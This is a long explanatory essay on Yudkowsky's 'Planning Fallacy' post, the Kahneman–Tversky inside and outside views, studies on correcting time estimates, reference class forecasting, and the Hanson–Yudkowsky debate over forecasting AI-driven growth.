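# Yudkowsky's "Planning Fallacy" post and correcting estimates with the outside view

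## What the 2007 post says and where its ideas come from

The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s and at the same time proposed a remedy, which is to find out how long comparable projects took before trusting an estimate built from the plan. On 17 September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, described both in *Planning Fallacy*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Members of the rationalist community, which formed around that blog and its successor LessWrong, have linked to the post ever since when writing about procrastination, punctuality and forecasts of advanced AI.

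### Kahneman's curriculum team

Yudkowsky published a companion post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the same day. It is almost entirely a quotation from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo. The quoted story is the easiest introduction to the vocabulary.

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. Kahneman later recalled in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team had met every Friday afternoon for about a year and had a detailed syllabus outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write on a slip of paper how many months they would need to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months.

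Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development, Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, to recall other teams that had tried to write a curriculum where none existed. He asked how long those teams had needed to finish from the stage his own team had reached. After a long silence, Fox said that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether the present team was better than the others, and Fox said that its resources and potential were, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

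The slips of paper recorded an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the present case, usually made by imagining the steps to completion. Fox's answer gave an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, setting aside the details of the present one. The earlier teams Fox had in mind are the *reference class*, the past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one. The 40% who gave up and the seven to ten years the others took are *base rates*, which measure how often or how late something happened within the reference class.

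Since Kahneman had asked everyone for a slip, Fox had presumably guessed 30 months at most, even though he remembered many teams that took seven years. Nobody drew on that knowledge until Kahneman asked the question differently. The team didn't challenge the numbers, but taking them seriously meant scrapping the project, so they quietly stopped discussing them. The story is weak evidence because it covers one project and relies on one expert's memory, and because it was written up years later by a psychologist who had a theory to illustrate.

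### The theory behind the story

That theory comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published as a paper in 1979. They distinguish "singular" information, which is evidence about the particular case, from "distributional" information, which is how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. People rely heavily on singular information even when it is scanty, and give distributional information too little weight.

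In planning, this habit makes estimates too optimistic. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large, and people are bad at judging that chance intuitively. (If ten independent hazards each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is only about 35%.) Adding a margin for slippage is seldom enough, because the padded figure stays too close to the original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky therefore suggest asking how long similar projects usually take, instead of trying to foresee how the plan might fail.

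Their full procedure has five steps, and it keeps more of the inside view than later summaries tend to let on. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes within it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, and then moves the estimate toward the class average by an amount that depends on that judgment:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

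Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. It ranges from 0, when intuition is worthless and the forecast is the class average, to 1, when intuition predicts perfectly and the estimate needs no correction. In the worked example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

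Choosing the reference class also takes judgment. The book could be grouped with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broader class gives better statistics but a looser comparison. Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions had hardly any usable class, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia, so the expert must rely on the particulars of the case. Sometimes changing the units helps. New products may differ too much for their costs to be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be compared, because those reflect how realistically people plan. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated any of these procedures.

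Sixteen years later, Kahneman and Lovallo replaced the original terms, "internal" and "external" approach, with "inside" and "outside" view. They also made a stronger claim, that given equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate. They conceded that it is conservative and will miss extreme and exceptional events. They also reported that people who call themselves 99% sure of an answer are typically right about 80% of the time, but show no overconfidence when asked afterwards how many questions they got right. People judge a single answer by their reasons for it, but they seem to estimate the count from their past record.

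The economist Robin Hanson brought the distinction to the circles Yudkowsky was writing in. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, sent to a futurist mailing list in October 2005, two years before Yudkowsky's post on student essays, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

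In July 2007 Hanson returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias with *Beware the Inside View*, which quotes Kahneman and Lovallo at length and starts from a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times Hanson felt sure of having tried every possible piece in a gap, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing. But that seemed unlikely on general grounds, and Hanson relied on that judgment instead. One piece turned out to be missing. Hanson suggests that most ways of overcoming bias, perhaps all, work like this, by letting an outside view overrule an inside one, but leaves open which outside views are valid and what would motivate anyone to apply them.

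### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky's post, two months later, is narrower and more practical. It opens with three famous overruns. Denver International Airport opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. The Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European countries developed together, was 54 months late and cost $19 billion instead of $7 billion. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in 1963 for $7 million, but it opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The Opera House figures come from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which dates the estimate to 1957 and notes that the building that opened was a scaled-down version.

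The other figures are less certain. A footnote to the post mentions $3.1 billion as an alternative for Denver, which is the overrun given in *Inside the Planning Fallacy* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 2002), the review chapter the post relies on most. The chapter also reports that the Eurofighter's cost rose from 20 billion to 45 billion "Eurodollars" and that its entry into service slipped from 1997 to 2002. The post's Eurofighter figures differ, but this matters little because the cost more than doubled in both accounts.

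Yudkowsky acknowledges that three notorious disasters don't prove anything about planning in general. He asks whether people know these cases only because disasters attract attention, and whether they reflect bureaucracy or bad incentives in government. He answers "Yes, very probably," but claims that a separate cognitive bias is also at work, and that it appears when individuals plan their own affairs too. Kahneman and Tversky had made a similar argument. They held that wishful thinking accounts for some underestimates, but that people often underestimate time or cost even when they are penalized for it.

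To show that the bias exists apart from politics, Yudkowsky cites a study of students, who had no contract to win. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked them for the dates by which they thought they were 50%, 75% and 99% likely to finish a personal academic project. The proportions who finished by those dates were 13%, 19% and 45% respectively, so more than half missed the date they had thought they were 99% likely to meet.

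The 13% is arguably more informative than the 45% that Yudkowsky and the psychologists both emphasize. If the students had only been overconfident, their range of dates would have been too narrow but centered correctly, and half of them would still have finished by their 50% date. Only 13% did, so the middle of their range was also far too early.

Some commenters objected that students procrastinate, or that work expands to fill the time available, so the fault may lie in how students work rather than how they estimate. Another commenter's reply seems right. The researchers had asked the students when they would finish, and students who procrastinate can allow for that in the date they name. A stronger objection is that a student who doubts the project will ever be finished can't honestly name a date by which they are 99% sure to finish it.

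Yudkowsky argues that people set the middle so early because the plan they call "realistic" is really a best-case plan. He cites *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), which found no significant difference between the dates students gave for a realistic scenario and for a best case. He also says that reality usually turns out somewhat worse than the worst case. This goes further than the paper's results, since the worst-case dates in its first experiment proved too pessimistic.

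### The remedy and its two supporting studies

Yudkowsky's remedy is the outside view, in which a planner deliberately stops thinking about what makes this project special and looks up how long "broadly similar projects" took. He grants that this feels wrong, since a forecast that uses everything one knows about a task ought to beat one that ignores most of it. He answers that detail makes forecasts worse, and uses Christmas shopping as his example.

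Buehler and his colleagues had one group of people describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas on average. Detailed planning thus made predictions more optimistic without changing when people finished, and the average error grew from about one day to more than four. This is good evidence against trying to improve an estimate by planning in more detail. The study didn't test the outside view directly, because neither group tried it.

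The study of Japanese students comes closer. They expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had usually completed similar work, the students said one day before the deadline. Like Fox, the students already knew enough to make the better forecast, and Yudkowsky calls the result "the power of the outside view over the inside view."

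The match is striking, but it is between group averages, so it doesn't show how well each student's memory would have predicted when that student finished. The deadline also partly explains the match. One commenter pointed out that if the faculty had granted an extra week, most students would probably have taken it and again finished a day early. "One day before the deadline" is therefore a poor measure of how long an essay takes, even though it predicts well when one will arrive.

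Yudkowsky adds that experienced outsiders, who know less about the project but remember others like it, are often much more accurate than the people doing the work. He cites no study for this claim, though it supports his final recommendation to ask such an outsider.

His rule is also stricter than Kahneman and Tversky's. They move the planner's estimate part of the way toward the class average, while Yudkowsky tells the planner to use the record of past projects and ignore "any of the special properties of this project," which amounts to setting ρ to zero in the formula. The curriculum team's experience gives some reason to side with him. The middle of the team's guesses was 24 months, and the middle of Fox's range was 102. With the editor's ρ of 0.6, the formula gives about 55 months, little more than half of the eight years the team needed. Only a ρ close to zero gives an estimate near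 the actual time, and that may well have been the correct value for people who had never written a curriculum before. For an experienced builder on a twentieth house, however, the strict rule discards useful information.

Even in the anecdote, Kahneman went beyond the statistics and asked Fox whether anything distinguished the team from the others. The answer happened to be no, but Yudkowsky's rule leaves that question out.

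### The limits the post sets

Yudkowsky calls the remedy "fairly reliable" only for someone doing something broadly similar to a class of previous projects, a condition he would press much harder in later arguments about AI. He also says that it suits personal planning and some small-scale work in organisations, but "won't work for messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport." This second condition is odd because all three of the post's opening examples are on that scale, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain it. Perhaps he was thinking of incentives, since a better forecast is of little use to officials who need a low number. Kahneman and Tversky applied the remedy to projects of any size, as long as there were comparable cases.

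The post ends without this caution. Yudkowsky writes that the outside answer will sound hideously long and will show no understanding of why this particular task should go faster, then adds, "This answer is true. Deal with it." The bluntness makes sense as advice to a student with an essay due, because the special reasons always feel compelling and, as Kahneman's team shows, people easily set aside a number they dislike. Taken literally, though, it claims too much, because a reference class gives a range of outcomes, and Fox's range included a 40% chance that the team would never finish.

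## What experiments and project records show about the correction

Psychologists have shown many times that people expect to finish their own projects earlier than they do. There is less evidence on whether looking at the past makes their estimates more accurate, and it gives weaker support to Yudkowsky's advice.

How accurate a set of forecasts is depends on the measure. The *bias* is the average error, with early misses offsetting late ones. The *absolute error* is the average size of the misses, whichever way they go. A student who predicts a date ten days too early for one essay and ten days too late for the next has no bias but an absolute error of ten days.

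### How people's own estimates go wrong

In the first study of their 1994 paper, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. They asked when the students would submit, and when they would submit if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could." The best estimates averaged 33.9 days and the worst cases 48.6 days, but the students took an average of 55.5 days. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and only about half met the worst-case date. These figures leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

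The estimates were much too early, but students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later. The correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.77. At that correlation, Kahneman and Tversky's formula would keep about three quarters of the gap between a student's estimate and the class average, whereas Yudkowsky's rule would discard all of it.

The worst-case dates had a bias of 6.9 days, compared with 21.6 for the best estimates, but their absolute error was no smaller (23.2 days compared with 22.6). This was because many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate, hardly any finished well before it, and a few finished very late.

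Suppose five students finish 0, 0, 5, 5 and 90 days after their predicted dates. They are 20 days late on average, so adding 20 days to every forecast removes the bias. But the four forecasts that were nearly right are now 15 or 20 days too late, and the fifth is still 70 days too early. The average absolute error rises from 20 days to 28, because a uniform correction doesn't distinguish the student who will be very late from the others.

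A second study found the same optimism about coursework and household jobs such as fixing a bicycle, even when the researchers warned students that their predictions would be checked. In a third, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 74% of their thoughts were about the future and only 7% about the past. Possible obstacles made up 3%, and when students did mention the past, they mostly recalled successes. This fits the inside-view explanation well. Students who mentioned their past weren't significantly more likely to finish on time, but too few did so for the comparison to mean much.

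The same students explained why an earlier project of theirs had run late, and then why a friend's had. They gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for the friend's. To a student who blames last term's delay on a broken printer, that delay seems to have no bearing on this term. But the students chose which delay to explain, so they may have picked delays that really were exceptional.

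### Imagining the worst

*Planning Fallacy* calls the results of "realistic" and best-case scenarios "indistinguishable," which slightly overstates what Newby-Clark and colleagues found. A fair summary is that the realistic results were close to the best-case ones. Students who wrote a best-case scenario expected to finish 2.37 days before the deadline if it came true, and those who wrote a realistic one expected to finish 1.43 days before. That difference wasn't significant with only about 26 students in each group, but independent raters could tell the scenarios apart. They scored the best cases 8.5 out of 10 for optimism, the realistic ones 7.4 and the worst cases 2.7.

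The thesis results support the post's remark that reality is usually worse than the worst case, although the difference there wasn't significant either. The coursework was finished a little under a day before the worst-case dates.

Yudkowsky is right that imagining the worst doesn't cure the optimism, but he seems to be wrong about why. The post says people "don't visualize enough Murphyness," meaning they fail to imagine enough going wrong. But the students' worst-case scenarios contained nearly six problems each, compared with about one for every two realistic scenarios. The students set those problems aside when asked afterwards when they would really finish, and gave much the same dates as students who had imagined everything going well.

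### Using one's own record

The most direct test of the post's remedy is the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, due in either one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and used their past experience to write a plausible story of how that could happen.

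| | No prompt | Recalled the past | Linked the past to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past made no significant difference. Students who only did this still predicted an early finish, even though they had just written that they usually finish about a day before a deadline. Linking the past to the task removed the bias, and twice as many students finished by their predicted date as in the group with no prompt. But the forecasts were no closer to the actual finish dates on average, because some were now too late instead of too early.

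It isn't certain that remembering past finishing times corrected the students' predictions even there, because the two had no significant correlation. Writing a gloomier story might have been enough to correct them. The later finding that students ignore their own worst-case stories makes this less likely.

None of the groups did quite what Yudkowsky recommends, which is to adopt the past figure outright, but the averages give some idea of what would have happened if they had. Across all groups, students remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which would give a prediction of day 5.7 for a one-week assignment and day 12.7 for a two-week one.

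| | One-week deadline | Two-week deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from memory | day 5.7 | day 12.7 |
| Students' own forecast | day 3.9 | day 7.9 |
| Actual finish | day 4.3 | day 9.1 |
| Miss by the base rate | 1.4 days too late | 3.6 days too late |
| Miss by own forecast | 0.4 days too early | 1.2 days too early |

The base rate missed by about three times as much as the students' own forecasts did. This compares group averages rather than individual errors, and the forecasts include those of the group whose bias the researchers had removed. But the individual data don't support the base rate either. Students' memories of their usual finishing time correlated only 0.19 with when they finished the tutorial, while their forecasts correlated 0.66.

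For the tutorial, the outside answer, which *Planning Fallacy* calls true, was less accurate than the optimistic answer it was meant to replace. But for the Japanese students' essays, the remembered figure was almost exactly right. Buehler and colleagues don't know why students did the tutorial so much earlier than usual. Perhaps an hour at a computer was easier to finish early than the assignments the students had in mind, in which case the reference class was wrong. The researchers conclude that they lack "compelling evidence" that people can improve their time estimates by recalling their past performance.

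### Asking an outsider

Yudkowsky thinks asking an experienced outsider is even better. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked each of 123 other students to predict when one student from the unprompted group would finish the tutorial. These observers all saw the student's deadline and prediction. Some also read the student's thoughts about the task, some read the student's memories of past assignments, and some read both.

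The observers used the past much more often. Of those who saw only the memories, 73% mentioned past performance in explaining their forecasts, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. But they overestimated the time needed, predicting that the tutorial would take 8.5 days when it took 6.8, while the students had predicted 5.5. Their absolute error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

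The observers were fellow students with no special experience, so the study doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about experienced outsiders. It does show that distance from a project isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. Still, about two thirds of the students finished by the observers' dates, while only 29% finished by their own, so the observer's date is the better choice for someone who loses far more by breaking a promise than by finishing early.

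Outsiders' predictions also depend on what they are told, and an outsider with no records to consult may just repeat the optimism or pessimism of that account. Newby-Clark and colleagues had students write either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about doing their tax returns, then showed each one to an observer, along with the instructions the writer had followed. Observers who read optimistic scenarios predicted that the writer would finish about 22 days before the deadline, and those who read pessimistic ones predicted about 6 days. The writers finished about 12 days before it on average, whichever kind they had written.

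Groups also don't necessarily use base rates when they have them. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an experiment in which Buehler and other colleagues told participants how long other groups had taken to finish a puzzle. Discussing the puzzle together still made participants' estimates more optimistic than their individual ones. The researchers suggest combining separate forecasts instead of discussing the question. This is also a reason to collect written estimates before anyone speaks, as Kahneman did.

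### Faulty memories and forgotten subtasks

Under the inside-view explanation, people have useful memories of past tasks but neglect them. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, proposed that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and repeat the error in their predictions. If so, recalling how long a task took last time won't help much. In a reply to Griffin and Buehler the same year, they argued that memory bias can exist alongside the planning fallacy.

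The two sides may disagree partly because they studied different kinds of task. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, points out that the "long" tasks in the memory research lasted perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, while Buehler's students did assignments spread over days or weeks. People may misjudge how many minutes they worked but still remember handing in an essay the night before it was due. Faulty memory can't easily explain the students' optimism about the tutorial, since their memories suggested they would finish later than they did.

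The memory explanation did lead to the best experimental evidence for the outside view. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long an earlier task had actually taken them before asking them to predict the time for a similar one. The students counted paper in one experiment and wrote an essay in another. In a third, the researchers told people at places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. These results suggest keeping a log of how long things take, or finding someone else's, rather than trusting memory.

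That evidence is about how long a task takes, but Yudkowsky's post is mostly about when projects get finished. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) stress this difference in *Backward planning*. A student who knows that an essay takes six hours can still misjudge when it will be finished, because the finishing date also depends on interruptions, competing work and putting off the start. People are also more optimistic about when they will finish than about how many hours they will spend.

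A competing remedy keeps the inside view but tries to make the plan more complete. In 2004 the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. People who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates, according to *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas. Detailed planning made people more optimistic in the Christmas-shopping study that Yudkowsky cites, but those people planned where, when and how they would shop. Such a plan describes everything going smoothly, whereas a list of recipients shows how much there is to do.

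Listing subtasks does not reliably correct estimates, though. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked students how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning italics and boldface, which are quick to add, lowered their estimates compared with mentioning no subtasks. Another experiment asked about getting ready for a date. Students who read about a step at the start (taking off jogging clothes) gave longer estimates than those who read about one at the end (putting on the chosen outfit). Carney (2023) found that listing subtasks raised estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance, and had yet to test whether the longer estimates were closer to actual completion times.

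### Correcting estimates by past overruns

*Reference class forecasting* is a formal procedure for applying the outside view, in which a project estimate is corrected by the recorded overruns of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, developed it for practical use from Kahneman and Tversky's work. In Friesdorf's description, the forecaster uses records to find how outcomes were distributed in a class of similar projects, then places the new project in that distribution. The result is an uplift, a percentage to add to the estimate.

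Suppose, with invented figures, that ten finished tram lines cost 95, 100, 105, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 170 and 220% of their original estimates, and that the promoters of a new line expect to spend £200 million. Five of the ten lines cost no more than 120% of their estimates, so an uplift of 20%, to £240 million, gives roughly an even chance that the budget will be enough. Eight cost no more than 150%, so a funder who will accept only a one-in-five risk of an overrun should set aside £300 million.

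The calculation starts from the promoters' own figure, so unlike Yudkowsky's rule, it uses what they know about this line's length and design. The forecaster must also decide how much risk to accept.

Friesdorf tested a version of the procedure on personal projects, where people can be randomly assigned to use it or not. Participants listed similar past projects and recalled how many days before or after their predicted date they had finished each one. In three of four studies, this made their predictions less optimistic. In the last study, with American adults, people in the control groups finished 0.44 days later than they had predicted, while people who used the procedure finished 0.42 days earlier, a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction.

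People who used the procedure seem to have overcorrected. They remembered finishing past projects about half a day late on average, but they predicted dates about 1.2 days later than the main control group did. The procedure apparently made them more cautious in general, but no better at telling which projects would run late. The result also leaves out 84 people whose deadlines had changed and 15 who hadn't finished, whose projects may well have gone most wrong.

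The method should suit large projects better, because their expected and actual costs are usually on record. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI first applied it to transport projects in 2004. Others have since used it for dams, sports arenas and oil and gas projects, and the American Planning Association has recommended it alongside conventional forecasting since 2005. Friesdorf writes, as do Wiese and colleagues, that tests have shown it to reduce time and cost overruns in large construction projects. In an overview for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Buehler also credits it with making such forecasts more accurate.

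These endorsements deserve some caution because they rest on publications by Flyvbjerg and co-authors, who are also the method's main advocates. Fewer overruns are also weak evidence of accuracy, since any large enough increase in budgets will reduce overruns, just as adding 20 days to every thesis estimate would make more students finish by their predicted date. A better test would compare corrected and uncorrected estimates with final costs for each project, and count the budgets that were too high as well as those that were too low.

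A different objection is that low estimates for public works are often deliberate. Buehler and colleagues say in their introduction that promoters may understate cost and time to win political approval, and a commenter on *Planning Fallacy* cites Flyvbjerg's own work on "strategic misrepresentation." Promoters who already know their figure is too low learn nothing from a table of past overruns. Incentives also affect honest estimates. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces their optimism, while paying them to finish quickly increases it.

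Reference class forecasting partly addresses this. Past overruns reflect both deception and honest error, so an uplift based on them corrects for both, and a funder can apply it without knowing which one made a particular estimate too low. Yudkowsky's claim that the outside view fails for projects as large as Denver's airport therefore looks mistaken as far as forecasting is concerned. If anything, the experiments suggest that personal planning is harder to correct, because few people keep records of their own predictions. But it is the funder who must insist on the uplift, and promoters who expect a 50% uplift have a reason to lower their first estimate further.

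## The dispute over where the outside view applies

The evidence so far concerns work that people have done many times before, such as essays, theses and transport projects. Yudkowsky and Hanson were already arguing in 2005 about a separate question, whether this evidence also supports base-rate forecasts of something that has never happened.

### The 2005 exchange

When Hanson suggested forecasting new technology from how long similar innovations had taken, Yudkowsky replied within a day that no past situation was similar enough to AI. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote, and anyone who put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed." He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to "independent and identically distributed," as repeated throws of the same die are. In his view, anything looser is an analogy, and people tend to choose analogies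 after deciding what the answer should be.

Hanson answered that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition, and that people can bias any method if they try hard enough. He then proposed a reference class for AI consisting of all the cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it. Counting how many of those events happened and how long they took would give a rough probability and date, even to someone who knew nothing else about the prediction. A regression on other features of the predictions could refine the estimate.

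Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen the reference class with the question already in view, and probably with some idea of what the data would show. He asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in "N". Nobody had compiled the cases either, so whoever did would tend to remember the hits or the failures, depending on which they wanted to find. Yudkowsky thought a forecaster could take an outside view only by looking up a statistical paper, or asking an expert, and learning what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing."

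A researcher could deal with selective memory by fixing the rules for inclusion before collecting cases. The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Yudkowsky said the class must be obvious but declined to list what makes it so, because a list would only give people more to argue about. A more usable test is whether the classes a sensible person might choose lead to similar estimates. Kahneman's team could have compared its curriculum with textbooks or with other committee projects, and either comparison would probably have given a completion date well after the team's own guesses. With AI, the estimate depends heavily on the class.

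The exchange also shows that Yudkowsky accepted this limit two years before he wrote *Planning Fallacy*, so he didn't invent it later to protect his views on AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

In 2008 Hanson made the kind of forecast that Yudkowsky had called impossible. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* divides history into eras of steady growth. Over about 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Hanson more tentatively adds an earlier era in which animal brains grew.

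Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and each transition took less time than the economy had needed to double once in the old era. Very few inventions have had such an effect. Even computers had little visible effect on the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003. In *Meta Is Max*, also from 2008, Hanson suggests that the exceptions made people better at improving, though the first farmers and industrialists weren't much better at producing things than their immediate ancestors. Hanson reasoned that if another such change came, the world economy would soon double every week to a month.

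Hanson based this forecast on an economic argument as well as the pattern. He argued that human labour is the scarcest input in the economy, with about two thirds of income in rich countries going directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would remove that limit, because factories can make machines much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. The machines would become cheaper as computing did, and heavier use would speed up improvements in computers. He granted that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thought it also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see."

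Kahneman and Lovallo had described the outside view as conservative. But Hanson used it to make a forecast that most economists would have found wild, so he can't fairly be accused of assuming that the future will look like the recent past.

### How much the forecast depends on the figures

The calculation divides the present doubling time by the speed-up at some past transition. Yudkowsky later quoted Hanson's doubling times as 34 million years for animal brains, 230,000 for hunters, 860 for farmers, and 58 for early industry, falling to 15 now. The speed-up from hunters to farmers was 230,000 ÷ 860, or about 267. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about three weeks. The other transitions give different answers.

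| Past transition repeated | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunters | 148 times | 5 weeks |
| Hunters to farmers | 267 times | 3 weeks |
| Farmers to present industry | 57 times | 3 months |
| Farmers to early industry | 15 times | 1 year |
| Early to present industry | 4 times | 4 years |

The last two rows count the 58-year phase as a separate era. Including them stretches the range from three weeks to four years, a factor of about 70.

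None of the rows gives the "1-2 weeks" that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two curves to the same history, which explains the discrepancy. One curve adds the eras together and yields the doubling times in Yudkowsky's list. The other, which Hanson preferred, allows a more gradual changeover. It treats the world as still halfway through the industrial transition and puts industry's eventual doubling time at 6.3 years. Starting from 6.3 years instead of 15, Hanson got 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The "week to a month" in the magazine article also seems to depend on the 6.3-year figure, since speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months.

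The two curves fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data can't show which is right. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and the brain series doesn't measure economic output. A growth modeller commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* thought the long-run data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

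The timing is even less certain. If industry lasts for about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition was already overdue in 2008. If it lasts for as many as the brain era did, the transition should come by around 2075, according to Hanson.

Every row implies growth far above anything the world economy has sustained, since even a four-year doubling time means about 19% a year. But every row also depends on the assumption that another transition like the past ones is coming, and Yudkowsky doubted that the past ones were of the same kind.

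### Similar causes

Yudkowsky replied in June 2008 with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue based on Plato's *Phaedo*. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and souls must survive in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that dying and falling asleep are different processes. Plato accuses him of special pleading and compares him to a software manager who insists that this project has better programmers than the others.

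Phaecrinon answers that textbook projects resemble each other because much the same forces delay all of them, whereas life and death share only a surface pattern with sleep and waking. One could as easily compare life to a candle that burns out and never relights. When several comparisons are plausible, each side can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, and neither has a way to settle the matter. If they argue instead about how the process works internally, they might at least be able to test their claims.

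Phaecrinon's main example of a successful inside view is engineering. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no record of earlier landings, because they could calculate how each part would behave. Plato replies that people trust engineers' calculations only because such calculations have often worked before, so they are still using an outside view to decide when to use the inside one. This is a good point, and it counts against Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI, because detailed reasoning about machine minds had no comparable record in 2008.

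Yudkowsky also ends the dialogue with an objection from Plato that Phaecrinon doesn't answer. Plato says that arguing about causes may be easier, but that doesn't make the conclusions more accurate. Even a poor outside view, he says, might beat the best inside view available.

Yudkowsky answered that November in *The Weak Inside View*, a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He sorts problems by what the forecaster knows. Detailed calculation works when the parts are precisely predictable, as in a Moon rocket. The outside view works better when many similar cases exist and planners are usually too optimistic. Both fail for something new with different causes behind it. The best remaining option is then the *weak inside view*, which means reasoning from causes to a qualitative prediction, without precise numbers or dates, and only where the arguments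 strongly favour one side.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would predict faster progress, but not how much faster, and he wouldn't assume that it stays exponential. Extending the old curve past that point assumes that the trend doesn't depend on who does the engineering.

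This seems right, but it supports less than Yudkowsky wanted. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overpowered everyone else, an event Yudkowsky called "foom." Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. A forecast of foom doesn't include dates or growth rates, but it is still very specific, and it needs a longer chain of reasoning than the claim that faster engineers make faster progress.

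Yudkowsky wondered how well causal reasoning had done in the past when it conflicted with a trend, but couldn't think of a case. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, later offered one in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). The speed at which processors carry out steps in sequence had risen steadily for decades, through several changes of technology. Reasoning from power use and heat suggested that the rise would stop around 2005, and the trend broke down in 2004.

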